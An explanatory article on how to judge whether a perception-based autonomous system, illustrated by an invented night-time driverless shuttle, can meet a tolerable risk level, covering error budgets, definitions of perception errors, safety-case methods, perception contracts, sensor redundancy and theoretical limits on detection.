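# Assessing the safety of perception-based autonomous systems when the difficulty of the perception task is not known in advance

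## Why the difficulty of a perception task matters for safety, and why it is hard to foresee

A perception-based autonomous system, such as a driverless car, a drone, a driverless train or a warehouse robot, uses sensor data to decide how to move. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) defines a system as safe once its risk, which depends on how frequent and how severe the harm is, falls below the tolerable risk for that use. Anyone who assesses the system's safety therefore has to estimate its risk and compare it with the level society accepts. Engineers can tell early on whether the designs of many machines will meet this standard, but often nobody can when safety depends on perception.

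The following example and its numbers are invented. A town wants a driverless electric shuttle to carry up to eight passengers at a time between its railway station and its hospital, three kilometres apart, on streets shared with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The shuttle has a top speed of 20 km/h and no staff on board. It has cameras, a radar and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). It has to run at night because the last train arrives after eleven, and part of the route has no street lamps. The shuttle must stop whenever a pedestrian is in its path or about to step into it. The town will sign only if the makers promise a level of safety in writing, and they must do so before they know whether anyone can make night-time pedestrian detection that reliable.

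### From the sensor to the brakes

*Autonomy 2.0* (Jain, Del Pero et al., 2021), a paper from the self-driving group at the ride-hailing company Lyft, describes the usual chain of software in a self-driving car. Perception turns raw camera, lidar and radar data into a list of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, with their positions and sizes. Prediction estimates where each will go in the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and speed, and a controller converts these into steering and speed signals.

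An error at the start of this chain carries through to the later steps. If perception misses a pedestrian, the planner computes a path through the spot where she is standing, and working brakes do not help. For this reason, Simon Burton, then a safety expert at the car supplier Bosch, called perception a bottleneck of the safety argument in the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018). *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (2025) lists poor visibility, glare and occlusion (one object hiding another) among the common causes of failure.

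The *perception task* is what the system must work out from its sensor data. For the shuttle, this is where the pedestrians are. The term refers to the problem, not the component that solves it, so two firms can build quite different detectors for the same task. Adding a sensor, however, changes the task because it changes the data. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which the system is meant to operate. The shuttle's ODD covers the three-kilometre route, speeds up to 20 km/h, day and night, and rain but not snow.

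Things can go wrong inside the ODD without any part breaking. Suppose the shuttle's detector is weak at picking out dark coats against wet asphalt. Engineers call this a *performance insufficiency*, a limit on what a working system can do that creates a hazard. On most evenings it does no harm. But one evening, an oncoming car's headlights reflect off the road and reduce the contrast, so the shuttle fails to detect a man in a dark coat and drives on towards him. The glare is a *triggering condition*, a circumstance that turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour.

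*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data on which a system was trained or tested and the data it meets in use. If developers record all their data in September, the hoods and umbrellas people use in January will be new to a pedestrian detector. The National Academies committee warns against trusting a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and adds that coverage is hard to define. Camera and lidar data have so many dimensions that every input is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel.

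One defence is a *runtime monitor*, a component that checks during operation whether the perception output is trustworthy. Some monitors detect unfamiliar inputs, which *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) lists among the existing approaches. On the shuttle, such a monitor might cut the speed to walking pace.

Finally, the makers will have to put all this into a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that the shuttle is acceptably safe for this use. *Assurance uncertainty* is lack of knowledge about whether that argument is complete and valid. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) suggests measuring assurance by how unsure the assessor remains that the vehicle will behave acceptably in all relevant situations. For example, an assessor may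 be nearly certain that the detector misses few people in the test recordings but have little idea whether those recordings resemble the conditions the shuttle will meet next winter.

### Three ways a task can be too hard

Sometimes the sensor data do not contain the answer. If a child is standing behind a parked van, no light from her reaches the camera. A man in a black coat at the far edge of the headlight beam does reach the image, but he changes only a handful of pixels, and by less than the camera's own noise. The camera can therefore record the same pixel values whether he is there or the street is empty, and any rule the software applies to those values will sometimes be wrong. Statisticians call the error that remains under the best possible decision rule the *irreducible error*, or Bayes error. More training images cannot reduce it, so the makers have to change the data or the task.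 They could fit a thermal camera, persuade the town to light the dark stretch, or slow the shuttle down so that it can decide when the man is closer and fills more of the picture.

In other cases the data contain the answer, but present models, training data or computing power cannot extract it. In his University of York post, Burton describes a network that rates part of an image as 83 percent likely to be a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it rates the same object as 26 percent pedestrian and 67 percent road sign. The information is very unlikely to have disappeared between the two frames, so the fault lies in the extraction. Burton traces such weaknesses to an incomplete understanding of the environment, subtle differences between training and use, too few examples of critical situations, and the complexity of the inputs.

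If someone who looks through the shuttle's recordings can point to the pedestrian every time, the recordings contain the information needed to detect the pedestrian. If the person cannot, the information may still be there, since a program might find a pattern in lidar returns that no human eye would notice. When the information is there, more night recordings, a better model or a more powerful on-board computer can improve detection. Burton also recommends using dissimilar sensors in parallel and adding plausibility checks, for instance that a pedestrian in the middle of one image should not disappear milliseconds later. But the makers may need a method that nobody has invented yet, and they cannot schedule its invention. In the meantime, they can run the shuttle by day.

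The shuttle may also be good enough without its makers being able to show it. Jain and colleagues put the US crash rate at roughly five per million miles and expect that it will take hundreds of millions of miles of driving data to observe the rare events. If the shuttle covered 60,000 kilometres (about 37,000 miles) a year and crashed as often as the average American vehicle, it would crash about once in five years, so the town would learn very little from a first year without a crash. Inspectors cannot establish the network's reliability by examining it either, because, according to the National Academies committee, the internals of large networks are too hard to understand for anyone to find coverage gaps and errors that way.

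A better camera or model does not solve this problem, so the shuttle's makers need other evidence, or a safety case that depends less on the detector, perhaps because the shuttle drives very slowly wherever people are likely to cross. Burton thinks a perfect assurance argument at design time will never be possible, and so wants developers to keep monitoring performance in the field.

A team that blames a weak model when the input lacks the necessary information can spend years collecting training images to no effect. If the team instead mistakes a weak model for a fundamental limit, it may permanently abandon a night service that another year of work would have saved. Assuming that the system does not fail because no failures have been seen is more dangerous, since it leads the team to put the shuttle on the road.

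A *performance regime* is a range of conditions in which the required performance is reachable by ordinary methods, reachable only with better knowledge or methods, or not reachable at all. The lit streets near the station and the unlit stretch by the hospital may well belong to different regimes, and finding the border between them takes some mathematics. Proving what performance the system has reached is a separate problem, and the makers may not be able to do it even for the lit streets.

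### What engineers usually know in advance

For the brakes, by comparison, the shuttle's makers can calculate the stopping distance before they buy any parts. At 20 km/h the shuttle travels 5.6 metres a second. With firm braking at 3 metres per second squared, the formula v²/2a gives a stopping distance of 5.1 metres, and a half-second delay before the brakes engage adds 2.8 metres. The makers therefore know that the shuttle needs about 8 metres to stop, and that tyres can deliver that braking on wet asphalt.

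Regulators can rely on the same physics. In June 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, proposed allowing driverless vehicles without a brake pedal. The proposal would amend the standard that has governed light-vehicle brakes since 1995, but Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* reports that it would leave the standard's stopping distances unchanged.

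When engineers cannot calculate how a design will perform, they can draw on earlier designs. The National Academies committee cites a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flight sectors for commercial jets in 2022, and designers of the next airliner start from that record. The usual development sequence in safety engineering, the V-model, relies on this kind of knowledge. Engineers write the requirements first, then design, then test, because an error costs far more to fix late than during the analysis of requirements. A perception requirement that nobody can meet is such an error, and engineers tend to discover it in testing, if at all.

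Conventional projects also run late, and some fail. But a brake engineer has a formula that relates her design choices to the performance she has promised, while a perception engineer has no equally dependable way to predict from the number of training images what share of pedestrians the shuttle will miss on a wet night.

Results so far are not reassuring either. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs for comparing image-recognition programs, the committee counts a 5 percent error rate as excellent, whereas existing safety practice requires failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. The committee considers this gap essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone. The comparison is rough, because it sets mistakes per photograph against failures of a whole subsystem, and the shuttle's camera takes many images of a pedestrian as the shuttle approaches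 her. However, errors tend to occur together in images taken a few milliseconds apart, so the extra images help less than one might hope.

### Misjudgements since 1966

In an internal MIT memo, *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) planned to have summer workers build "a significant part of a visual system". Their programs were to divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the regions, and finally name the objects. The July scenes would contain non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background. For August he planned cigarette packs with writing on them, and after that tools and cups.

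Papert's aim was narrower than in later retellings, which have MIT setting its students to solve vision in one summer. His July goals look sensible even now, but he was wrong to treat the August goals as a short step from them. The breakthrough in naming everyday objects in ordinary photographs came 46 years later, in 2012, with a neural network called AlexNet. The pictures contained enough information, since people recognise a cup at a glance, but Papert's team lacked the methods, data and computing power to use it. Because people see so easily, the team had no warning of how hard the task would be for a computer.

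Forecasts of self-driving cars went wrong more often and more publicly. According to Jain and colleagues, Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that the cars were five years away, and Ford's autonomy team gave the same figure in 2016. Morgan Stanley expected "complete autonomous capability" as early as 2018, according to Quartz's *Timeline past present and future of self driving cars*. Rinehart (2024) recounts in *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* that General Motors promised to mass-produce cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2019, and Ford by 2021. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a list of twenty such predictions by executives from 2017. Eighteen have fallen due, and Brooks (2026) finds in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that none came true.

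Some of this was salesmanship, and Brooks applies a strict standard, since he does not count a car as driverless if it can call on a remote human for help. The missed dates are also only indirect evidence about perception, because Jain and colleagues attribute much of the delay to hand-written planning rules and the cost of road testing. But their point about rare events also applies to perception. The software of the time performed well in regular conditions but struggled with the "long tail" of road closures, accidents and people who break the traffic rules. A demonstration drive contains hardly any of these, so a system can look nearly finished when most of the difficulty remains.

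Other forecasts were more cautious. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, spoke in 2014 of a "multi-decade transition" and named the year 2035. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo, Google's sister company, was running a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like one, though with remote helpers. The service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

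The closest parallel to the shuttle is NHTSA's May 2024 order that all new light vehicles have automatic emergency braking from September 2029. By law such a standard must be "practicable", as NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) notes, so the agency was in effect vouching that carmakers could comply. The systems must detect pedestrians in darkness as well as in daylight, and brake for them at up to 45 mph, according to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline to 2031, citing tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* quotes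 the agency's administrator as saying, "The technology has not progressed as much as expected."

Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, and the agency reached its view after carmakers had petitioned against the rule and then challenged it in court. A failed braking test in the dark also does not show whether the camera recorded too little information or the software made poor use of it. How far the systems fall short depends on the rule's requirements, which include avoiding any contact with a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. The shuttle travels at 20 km/h, so its task is easier than that of any of these cars, but its makers cannot say whether night-time detection is feasible until they have decided how often it may fail.

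## Setting the error rate that perception must meet

How often the shuttle's night-time detection may fail depends on how much harm the town will tolerate, which engineers cannot calculate for it. The National Academies committee says that engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to agree on what risk is tolerable. The limit depends on the use, so the same aircraft has different limits in airline and military service. It has to be low enough to protect people from harm, but not so low that nobody can afford to try anything new.

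One reference point is the human driver. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, suggests that regulators start by requiring roughly the same average distance between failures as people achieve, which it puts at 500,000 miles. Jain and colleagues give a rate of five crashes per million miles, or one per 200,000 miles. The two figures presumably count different crashes, so a town that asks for "human-level safety" would have to specify which crashes it means.

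### From injuries per hour to misses per encounter

Suppose the town accepts one serious injury from missed pedestrians in ten million hours of driving, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. (This figure is fictitious, like all the others for the shuttle.) Twice an hour, on average, a pedestrian is in the shuttle's path or about to step into it, and the shuttle has to stop. When perception misses her, the result is a serious injury in one case out of ten. In the other nine she jumps back, or the shuttle happens to pass behind her. The permitted miss rate follows by division:

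10⁻⁷ injuries per hour ÷ (2 encounters per hour × 0.1 injuries per miss) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ misses per encounter

Perception can therefore miss at most one pedestrian in two million. A miss rate of one in 1,000 is 2,000 times this limit. The shuttle would cover 60,000 kilometres a year, which takes 5,000 hours at an average speed of 12 km/h. With a detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000, it would seriously injure about one person a year, compared with one in 2,000 years if it met the limit.

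The makers have some influence over both numbers in the divisor. If driving more slowly meant that only one miss in 100 caused a serious injury, the permitted miss rate would rise tenfold without any change to the detector. A route with half as many crossing pedestrians would double the permitted rate. Both numbers are estimates. The makers can count encounters by driving the route with a person at the wheel, but they cannot run an experiment to measure how often a miss injures someone, so they depend on simulation and accident records. The calculation also permits too high a miss rate, because it gives the whole budget to missed pedestrians, while in practice perception gets only a share of the vehicle's total risk.

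### What counts as an error

Setting an error rate requires agreement on what counts as an error. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) distinguish errors of existence (overlooking a pedestrian or reporting one who is not there), state (misjudging a pedestrian's speed) and classification (mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist). They found no common method for deciding when a vehicle perceives its surroundings "well enough". UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, requires manufacturers to report at least the rates of overlooked objects and false detections, but leaves the test procedure to them.

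Mobileye considers perception errors fairly simple to define. Two people who look will agree on whether there is a car in front of the vehicle, so engineers can count how often the system gets it wrong. In Mobileye's view, people disagree about driving decisions, such as whether to yield at a junction, because those decisions depend on what will happen next.

*Computer vision is badly defined*, an Apperceptive essay by a vision scientist who worked at the autonomous-driving company Perceptive Automata, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that developers have kept to questions with one right answer because those let them check whether a system works. But most of the useful questions that people answer by eye have no single right answer, and two people watching the same street may see different things. The essay favors judging a label by whether it helps the vehicle behave well, though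 it concedes that techniques for training on that basis hardly exist.

The shuttle's task includes both kinds of question. It is a fact that a woman is standing on the kerb, but whether she is about to step off it is a judgement until she does, and two people who label the recording may disagree. Czarnecki and Salay suggest using such disagreements to measure how vague a concept is. In their example, a pedestrian is a person within a road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle, and labellers could disagree about whether that includes the woman on the kerb.

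Mobileye avoids having to predict what other road users will do by writing planning rules that assume the worst case, within stated limits. The shuttle's makers could similarly have it stop for anyone within a metre of its path, whatever that person intends. Perception would then only have to establish where the person is, which someone can check with a tape measure. The disadvantage is that the shuttle would also stop for everyone waiting at the kerb for a friend. I expect most passengers would tolerate that at 20 km/h, but on a faster road it would make the service useless.

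A wrong output matters for safety only if it can make the vehicle do something harmful in that situation. The shuttle needs about 8 metres to stop, so the makers can define a miss as an encounter in which perception either has not reported the pedestrian by the time she is 8 metres away or loses her after that for long enough that the shuttle drives on. Failing to detect her at 40 metres is not a miss under this definition.

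Mobileye uses a narrower definition that counts only errors that inevitably lead to a crash. If every crash caused a serious injury, this definition would exclude the nine in ten misses that injure nobody from the shuttle's count, and the permitted rate would be 5 × 10⁻⁸ per encounter. The shuttle's safety would not change, but two suppliers with identical detectors could quote error rates that differ by a factor of ten, depending on which definition they used, so the town has to ask for the definition along with the number. The narrower definition also weakens Mobileye's claim that errors are easy to count, because nobody can tell from an image alone whether a crash was inevitable. That depends on the speed, the brakes and what the pedestrian does.

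### Why benchmark accuracy is a poor requirement

Czarnecki and Salay would set separate error limits for each kind of fact and each driving situation. They give the example of a road surface, where a big pothole matters for safety but slight roughness matters only for comfort. It would be simpler to write a score from a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled data on which developers compare systems, into the agreement with the town. But recall, a common score for detectors, measures only the share of real objects that the detector finds. It gives the same weight to a pedestrian on the far pavement 60 metres away as to one 9 metres ahead in the shuttle's lane.

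The score also doesn't show how errors are spread over time. Suppose two detectors both process ten images a second and have a recall of 95 percent. The first detector's misses are independent from image to image, so the chance that it misses a given pedestrian in ten consecutive images is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The second detects 19 out of 20 pedestrians in every image but never detects the twentieth, who is wearing a dark coat. A car relying on the second detector would drive into one pedestrian in 20 unless that pedestrian moved out of the way.

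According to the National Academies committee, machine-learning researchers usually evaluate a model only by its accuracy on the task. The committee wants benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would have to keep the risk below the limit across a range of assumptions about how often each scenario occurs. Suppose, for example, that 10 percent of the shuttle's encounters take place on the unlit stretch, and that it misses one pedestrian in 10 million on lit streets and 4.1 in a million on the unlit stretch. The average miss rate is then exactly 5 × 10⁻⁷. If early nightfall in winter raises the unlit share to 30 percent, the same detector's average rises to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is 2.6 times the budget.

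### Linking crashes to single images

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) sets out a safety-case method that connects the risk of the whole vehicle to the performance of its perception component. Other safety cases tended to have a claim about crashes per million miles at the top and a claim about detection rates at the bottom, with little in between to show how detection rates affect crashes.

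The method starts with a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception and divides it, as a risk budget, among *hazardous misperception patterns*. Each pattern combines a driving situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it, for example a left turn during which the system overlooks an oncoming car. Part of the budget goes to crashes that no pattern covers. The risk from each pattern is a product of three factors:

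crash risk = probability of a crash given the errors × probability of the errors in that situation × frequency of the situation

The shuttle's budget has the same form, with 0.1 injuries per miss, the miss rate and two encounters per hour. Salay and colleagues then split the error probability by conditions that affect perception without changing how the vehicle drives, such as rain or low light, and express it in terms of errors in single frames (images or lidar scans). Testers can measure frame errors, and only those that belong to a hazardous pattern count.

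In a case study by Salay and colleagues, a car with a lidar detector approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The detector processes ten frames a second, and the tracking software drops a car after nine consecutive misses. Physical analysis and simulation showed that interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, could cause a collision. For a collision to occur, the detector therefore has to miss the stopped car in at least 14 of the at most 55 frames during the approach. They tested the detector on recordings of a small German city on clear summer days, and treated scenes with more than ten objects within 40 metres as a separate, crowded condition.

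| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on that rate, with 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Limit on the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit on the share of such scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the error probability | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

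Crowded scenes contribute almost 90 percent of the total, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. This is because the sample has only 67 frames, so the true miss rate could be much higher than the measured one, and the probability of 14 misses rises steeply as the true rate increases. More recordings of crowded streets might lower the calculated risk considerably without any improvement to the detector.

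Multiplying this by the frequency of the situation, assumed to be one stopped car every 500 metres, gives a limit of 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, that is 0.008 per hour, or one crash in about 126 hours, which far exceeds the shuttle's budget even though the per-frame number is close to it. The real rate should be lower if the detector's misses are independent, because the calculation assumes a stopped car at every junction and treats any 14 misses as a crash, even when they are spread harmlessly over the approach.

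Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is the weak point. They consider it fair for typical cars, but expect that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If that happened with one car in 1,000, the error probability would be at least 10⁻³, ten times the limit they calculated. An assessor of the shuttle would want separate figures for typical pedestrians and for people in dark coats, in wheelchairs or under umbrellas.

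### Training a detector on the errors that matter

If some errors have worse consequences than others, developers can also account for this in training. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) begin with a *risk function*, which estimates how bad the consequences of a particular perception error in a particular state would be. They calculate it by replacing the perception system with a simple statistical model of its errors, then working out how the controller would respond and what would follow. An adjustable parameter determines how much weight the worst outcomes receive.

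Corso and colleagues use the risk function in two ways. Training normally adjusts a network to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures its errors, and they add the risk of each error to that number. They also generate more training images of states in which an error makes a large difference, measured as the risk of the worst error minus the risk of no error, so a state in which a collision will happen anyway gets little weight.

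They tested both techniques on a simulated aircraft that has to detect other aircraft by camera and avoid them. The baseline was a standard detector trained on 10,000 simulated images. In each of 1,000 test encounters, the two aircraft would come within 100 metres horizontally and 50 metres vertically of each other if neither took action. Adding images from risky states reduced these near-collisions by 33 percent, and using both techniques together reduced them by 37 percent. Changing the loss alone helped only slightly.

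On a separate set of 1,000 images, recall rose only from 0.38 to 0.39, and precision, the share of detections that are correct, rose from 0.78 to 0.79. Differences this small are within the variation between training runs, so a buyer comparing the detectors by these scores would have had no reason to prefer the safer one. The improvement in safety came from detecting aircraft when there was still just enough time to avoid them.

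The aircraft flew in straight lines and nearly head-on, and the method does not yet cover perception systems that combine information over time, as most vehicles' systems do. Corso and colleagues also state that it gives no safety guarantee. It helps developers use limited training data well, but they still need an error budget to judge when the detector is good enough. For the shuttle, they would have to define carefully how severe each outcome is. Detecting a pedestrian at 4 metres is too late to avoid a collision, but braking still reduces the speed of the impact, so the risk function should treat a detection at that distance as better than none.

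### Perception contracts

Another approach is to work out which perception errors the rest of the vehicle can tolerate, and then test whether perception's errors stay within that set. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois calls this set of tolerable errors a *perception contract*. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares it to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. If the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 mph, a driver who keeps the reading 5 mph below the limit will not speed.

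Suppose the shuttle's controller brakes when perception reports a pedestrian 12 metres ahead. The shuttle needs 8 metres to stop, so perception can overestimate the distance by up to 4 metres. If the reported distances are exact, perception can instead detect the pedestrian up to 0.7 seconds late, which is seven frames at ten frames a second. Both errors use up the same 4 metres, so the makers cannot allow the maximum of both. They can calculate these limits before they have a detector. They can also widen the margin by making the shuttle brake earlier, but it would then make more unnecessary stops.

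*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a contract as a rule that assigns a set of possible perception outputs to each true state of the vehicle. It must meet two conditions. *Conformance* means the real system's output always falls within the set, in all the environments the contract covers. *Correctness* means the vehicle stays safe whichever output in the set the controller receives. A larger set makes conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder.

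Engineers can prove correctness mathematically, because they have equations for the vehicle's motion and its controller. They have none for the perception software, which in these case studies is far too complex for the tools that verify neural networks, so they test conformance on samples. If a fraction p̂ of n samples falls within the contract, the true fraction p satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

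p ≥ p̂ − √(−ln δ / 2n)

With 10,000 samples and 99 percent confidence, the square root is 0.015. Even if every sample conformed, this formula would let the engineers claim only 98.5 percent conformance, and only for the mix of conditions they sampled from. The shuttle's budget allows one miss in two million encounters, so supporting a claim at that level would take a far larger test.

When no contract meets both conditions, Li and colleagues' algorithm narrows the range of environments until it finds either a contract that works or a case in which the system fails. They applied it to a camera-based landing system that guides an aircraft from 2,300 metres out, and to a racing drone that flies through gates. For both, they identified conditions in which the system met its safety requirement, given a conforming contract. For the landing system, they also found conditions that could make it fail,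 such as a low sun.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, used contracts to correct perception while a simulated car was driving. From each perception output, they inferred the states the car might be in and had the controller act on the riskiest. In 45 cruise-control scenarios that had ended in safety violations, the correction prevented 33, or 73 percent, and the corrected drives took 2.8 percent longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to contracts that did not fully match the perception software's real behaviour. The proof of correctness does not cover such failures, because it applies only to outputs within the contract.

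### The gap between the target and the technology

The National Academies committee, which describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, attributes the gap between ImageNet accuracy and safety-critical failure rates to statistical assumptions that discount rare events and to the lack of any guarantee that performance will hold across all operating conditions. It wants developers to redesign learned components to maintain a verified level of accuracy throughout their domain. Because no learned component will ever be perfect, it also wants engineers to design systems that meet the target even when their components do not, for instance by adding radar and lidar for cases where the camera fails.

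Mobileye's perception system has two subsystems, one that uses only cameras and another that uses lidar and radar. If the two fail independently, the probability that both miss an object is the product of their separate miss rates. Each subsystem can then have a much higher miss rate than the whole system is allowed, and the company can test each one separately.

If the shuttle's camera and lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their failures are independent, together they miss one in a million. That is twice the budget, but further improvement could close the gap. If the lidar instead misses one in ten of the people the camera misses, perhaps because a dark coat also reflects little laser light, the combined rate is one in 10,000, which is 200 times the budget. Which rate is closer to the truth depends on how much each sensor records of a man in a dark coat at night.

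## Checking whether the sensors carry enough information

Before choosing software or paying for any training, the shuttle's makers can investigate how much their sensors record of a man in a dark coat. If the irreducible error is higher than one miss in two million encounters, no detector that uses those sensors will meet the error budget.

Nobody can describe a real street completely enough to calculate this error rate exactly. Researchers have instead worked out the limits for simplified tasks, where they can also see what happens as the sensor gets worse.

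### Finding a road in a noisy picture

*High-Level and Generic Models for Visual Search* (Yuille and Coughlan, 1999) studies how to trace a road through an aerial photograph. It models the road as N short segments. After each segment, the road can continue in Q directions, such as left, straight on or right when Q is 3. A filter applied to every possible segment returns a reading, such as "edge" or "no edge". Pon gives the probability of each reading on the road, and Poff gives its probability elsewhere. PH gives the probability that the road takes each direction, and U gives all directions the same probability.

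A program finds the most probable road by scoring each candidate path and choosing the one with the highest total. It adds log2(Pon/Poff) for each reading and log2(PH/U) for the direction taken at each step. Suppose the filter returns "edge" on 90 percent of road segments and 10 percent of other segments, and the road goes straight 80 percent of the time, left 10 percent and right 10 percent. An "edge" reading adds 3.2 points and a "no edge" reading subtracts 3.2. Going straight adds 1.3 points and a turn subtracts 1.7.

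The program fails when a false path happens to collect enough "edge" readings from fields and hedges to outscore the road. How often this happens depends on a number that Yuille and Coughlan call an *order parameter*, after the quantities physicists use to distinguish the phases of a material:

K = 2B(Pon, Poff) + 2B(PH, U) − log2 Q

B is the Bhattacharyya distance between two probability distributions:

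B(P, R) = −log2 Σ √(P(y) R(y))

B is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The term 2B(Pon, Poff) measures how well the filter separates the road from its background. 2B(PH, U) measures how predictable the road's course is, and so how much knowing the usual course of roads helps. The program has to subtract log2 Q because every additional segment multiplies the number of candidate paths by Q.

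The expected number of false paths that score higher than the road changes with the road's length, N, roughly as 2^(−KN). With three possible directions at each of 20 segments, there are about 3.5 billion candidate paths. If the filter is right 90 percent of the time, a given false path has about a 1.3 in a billion chance of scoring higher than the road on the filter's readings alone, so the expected number that do is four or five. If the program also takes into account that roads mostly run straight, the expected number falls to 0.03.

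| Filter readings that are correct | K if the program knows how roads run | K if it assumes all directions are equally likely | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.17 | 0.81 | Easy |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.11 | Challenging |
| 80% | −0.58 | −0.94 | Impossible ("ultra") |

When K is positive, a longer road is easier to find, because each segment eliminates more false candidates than it adds. When K is negative, each segment adds more than it eliminates. Yuille and Coughlan call the change at K = 0 a *phase transition*. In the easy regime, a program can find the road without knowing how it typically runs. In the challenging regime, only a program with that knowledge can find it. In the regime they call "ultra", every program fails on average. These correspond to the three performance regimes of a perception task; here, ordinary methods lack knowledge of the target.

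In this example, the easy regime ends when the filter's accuracy falls below 91 percent, and the impossible regime begins at 88 percent. A team that tests the filter in slightly better weather than it will be used in could therefore place the task in the wrong regime.

Yuille and Coughlan tested the theory on artificial pictures. They used dynamic programming, a search method that always finds the highest-scoring path, so a poor search could not explain the failures. In the impossible regime, the highest-scoring path ran close to the true road but overlapped with it comparatively little.

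They also tried different kinds of road, such as winding "English" roads and "Roman" ones with long straights and occasional sharp bends. In the easy regime, a single general model is enough for several kinds of road, and it may need less computing than trying a special model for each. The shuttle's makers face a similar choice between one model of a pedestrian and separate models for people with umbrellas, wheelchairs or prams. A single model may be enough on the lit streets, but on the unlit stretch the detector may need all the information they can give it about how people look and move.

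### How firm the border is

The border's position depends partly on how one counts failures. The figure 2^(−KN) averages over all pictures, including unlucky ones in which the road itself produces poor readings, and these can raise the average a great deal. Yuille and Coughlan also give a version of K that compares false paths with a road of average appearance. It replaces the two Bhattacharyya terms with Kullback-Leibler divergences, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Under this version, the road in the example becomes impossible to find only when the filter's accuracy falls below 77 percent, so a filter that is right 80 percent of the time would belong in the challenging regime.

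Yuille and Coughlan consider the Bhattacharyya version more realistic because it allows for variation in the road's own score. They saw little change in the borders when they switched between the two versions, but here the border moves by eleven percentage points. An assessor should therefore treat a K slightly below zero as a warning that the task may be impossible, and ask for the calculation by both methods.

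The model also treats candidate paths as the branches of a tree, so a path that leaves the road can never rejoin it. Yuille and Coughlan acknowledge this simplification in *Convergence Rates of Algorithms for Visual Search*. McCulloch and Nahum (2026), in *Bayesian Tracking of a Diffusing Target in Two and Three Dimensions*, link road detection to tracking a target that wanders at random along a line. An observer with the correct model can track the target in the long run however weak the signal is, so there is no sharp border. But success here means only that the estimate stays within some finite distance of the target, which may be too large to be useful. For example, a shuttle that knows a pedestrian's position only to within 20 metres cannot decide whether to brake.

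### A dark coat on wet asphalt

Yuille, Coughlan and colleagues, in *Order Parameters for Minimax Entropy Distributions*, extended the theory to images in which the brightness of one pixel depends on its neighbours. They found that for several tasks, such as telling two textures apart, the probability of error falls as e^(−NK), where N is now the number of pixels. If the brightness values of both textures follow bell curves of the same width σ, with averages μA and μB, K is proportional to (μA − μB)²/σ², so halving the difference between the averages reduces K to a quarter.

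The shuttle's makers can do a similar calculation for the man in the dark coat. Suppose that at 8 metres, the shuttle's stopping distance, he covers 5,000 pixels, and his coat is darker than the asphalt by 0.2 times the noise in a single pixel. (These numbers are invented.) If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and the software knows exactly where he might be standing, the best rule adds up the brightness of those pixels and compares the total with a threshold. With the threshold halfway between "coat" and "asphalt", its error rate is

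Φ(−√n · d / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, n the number of pixels and d the difference in brightness. This gives 8 × 10⁻¹³, far below the permitted 5 × 10⁻⁷. If rain halves the contrast, the error rate rises to 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 400 times the budget.

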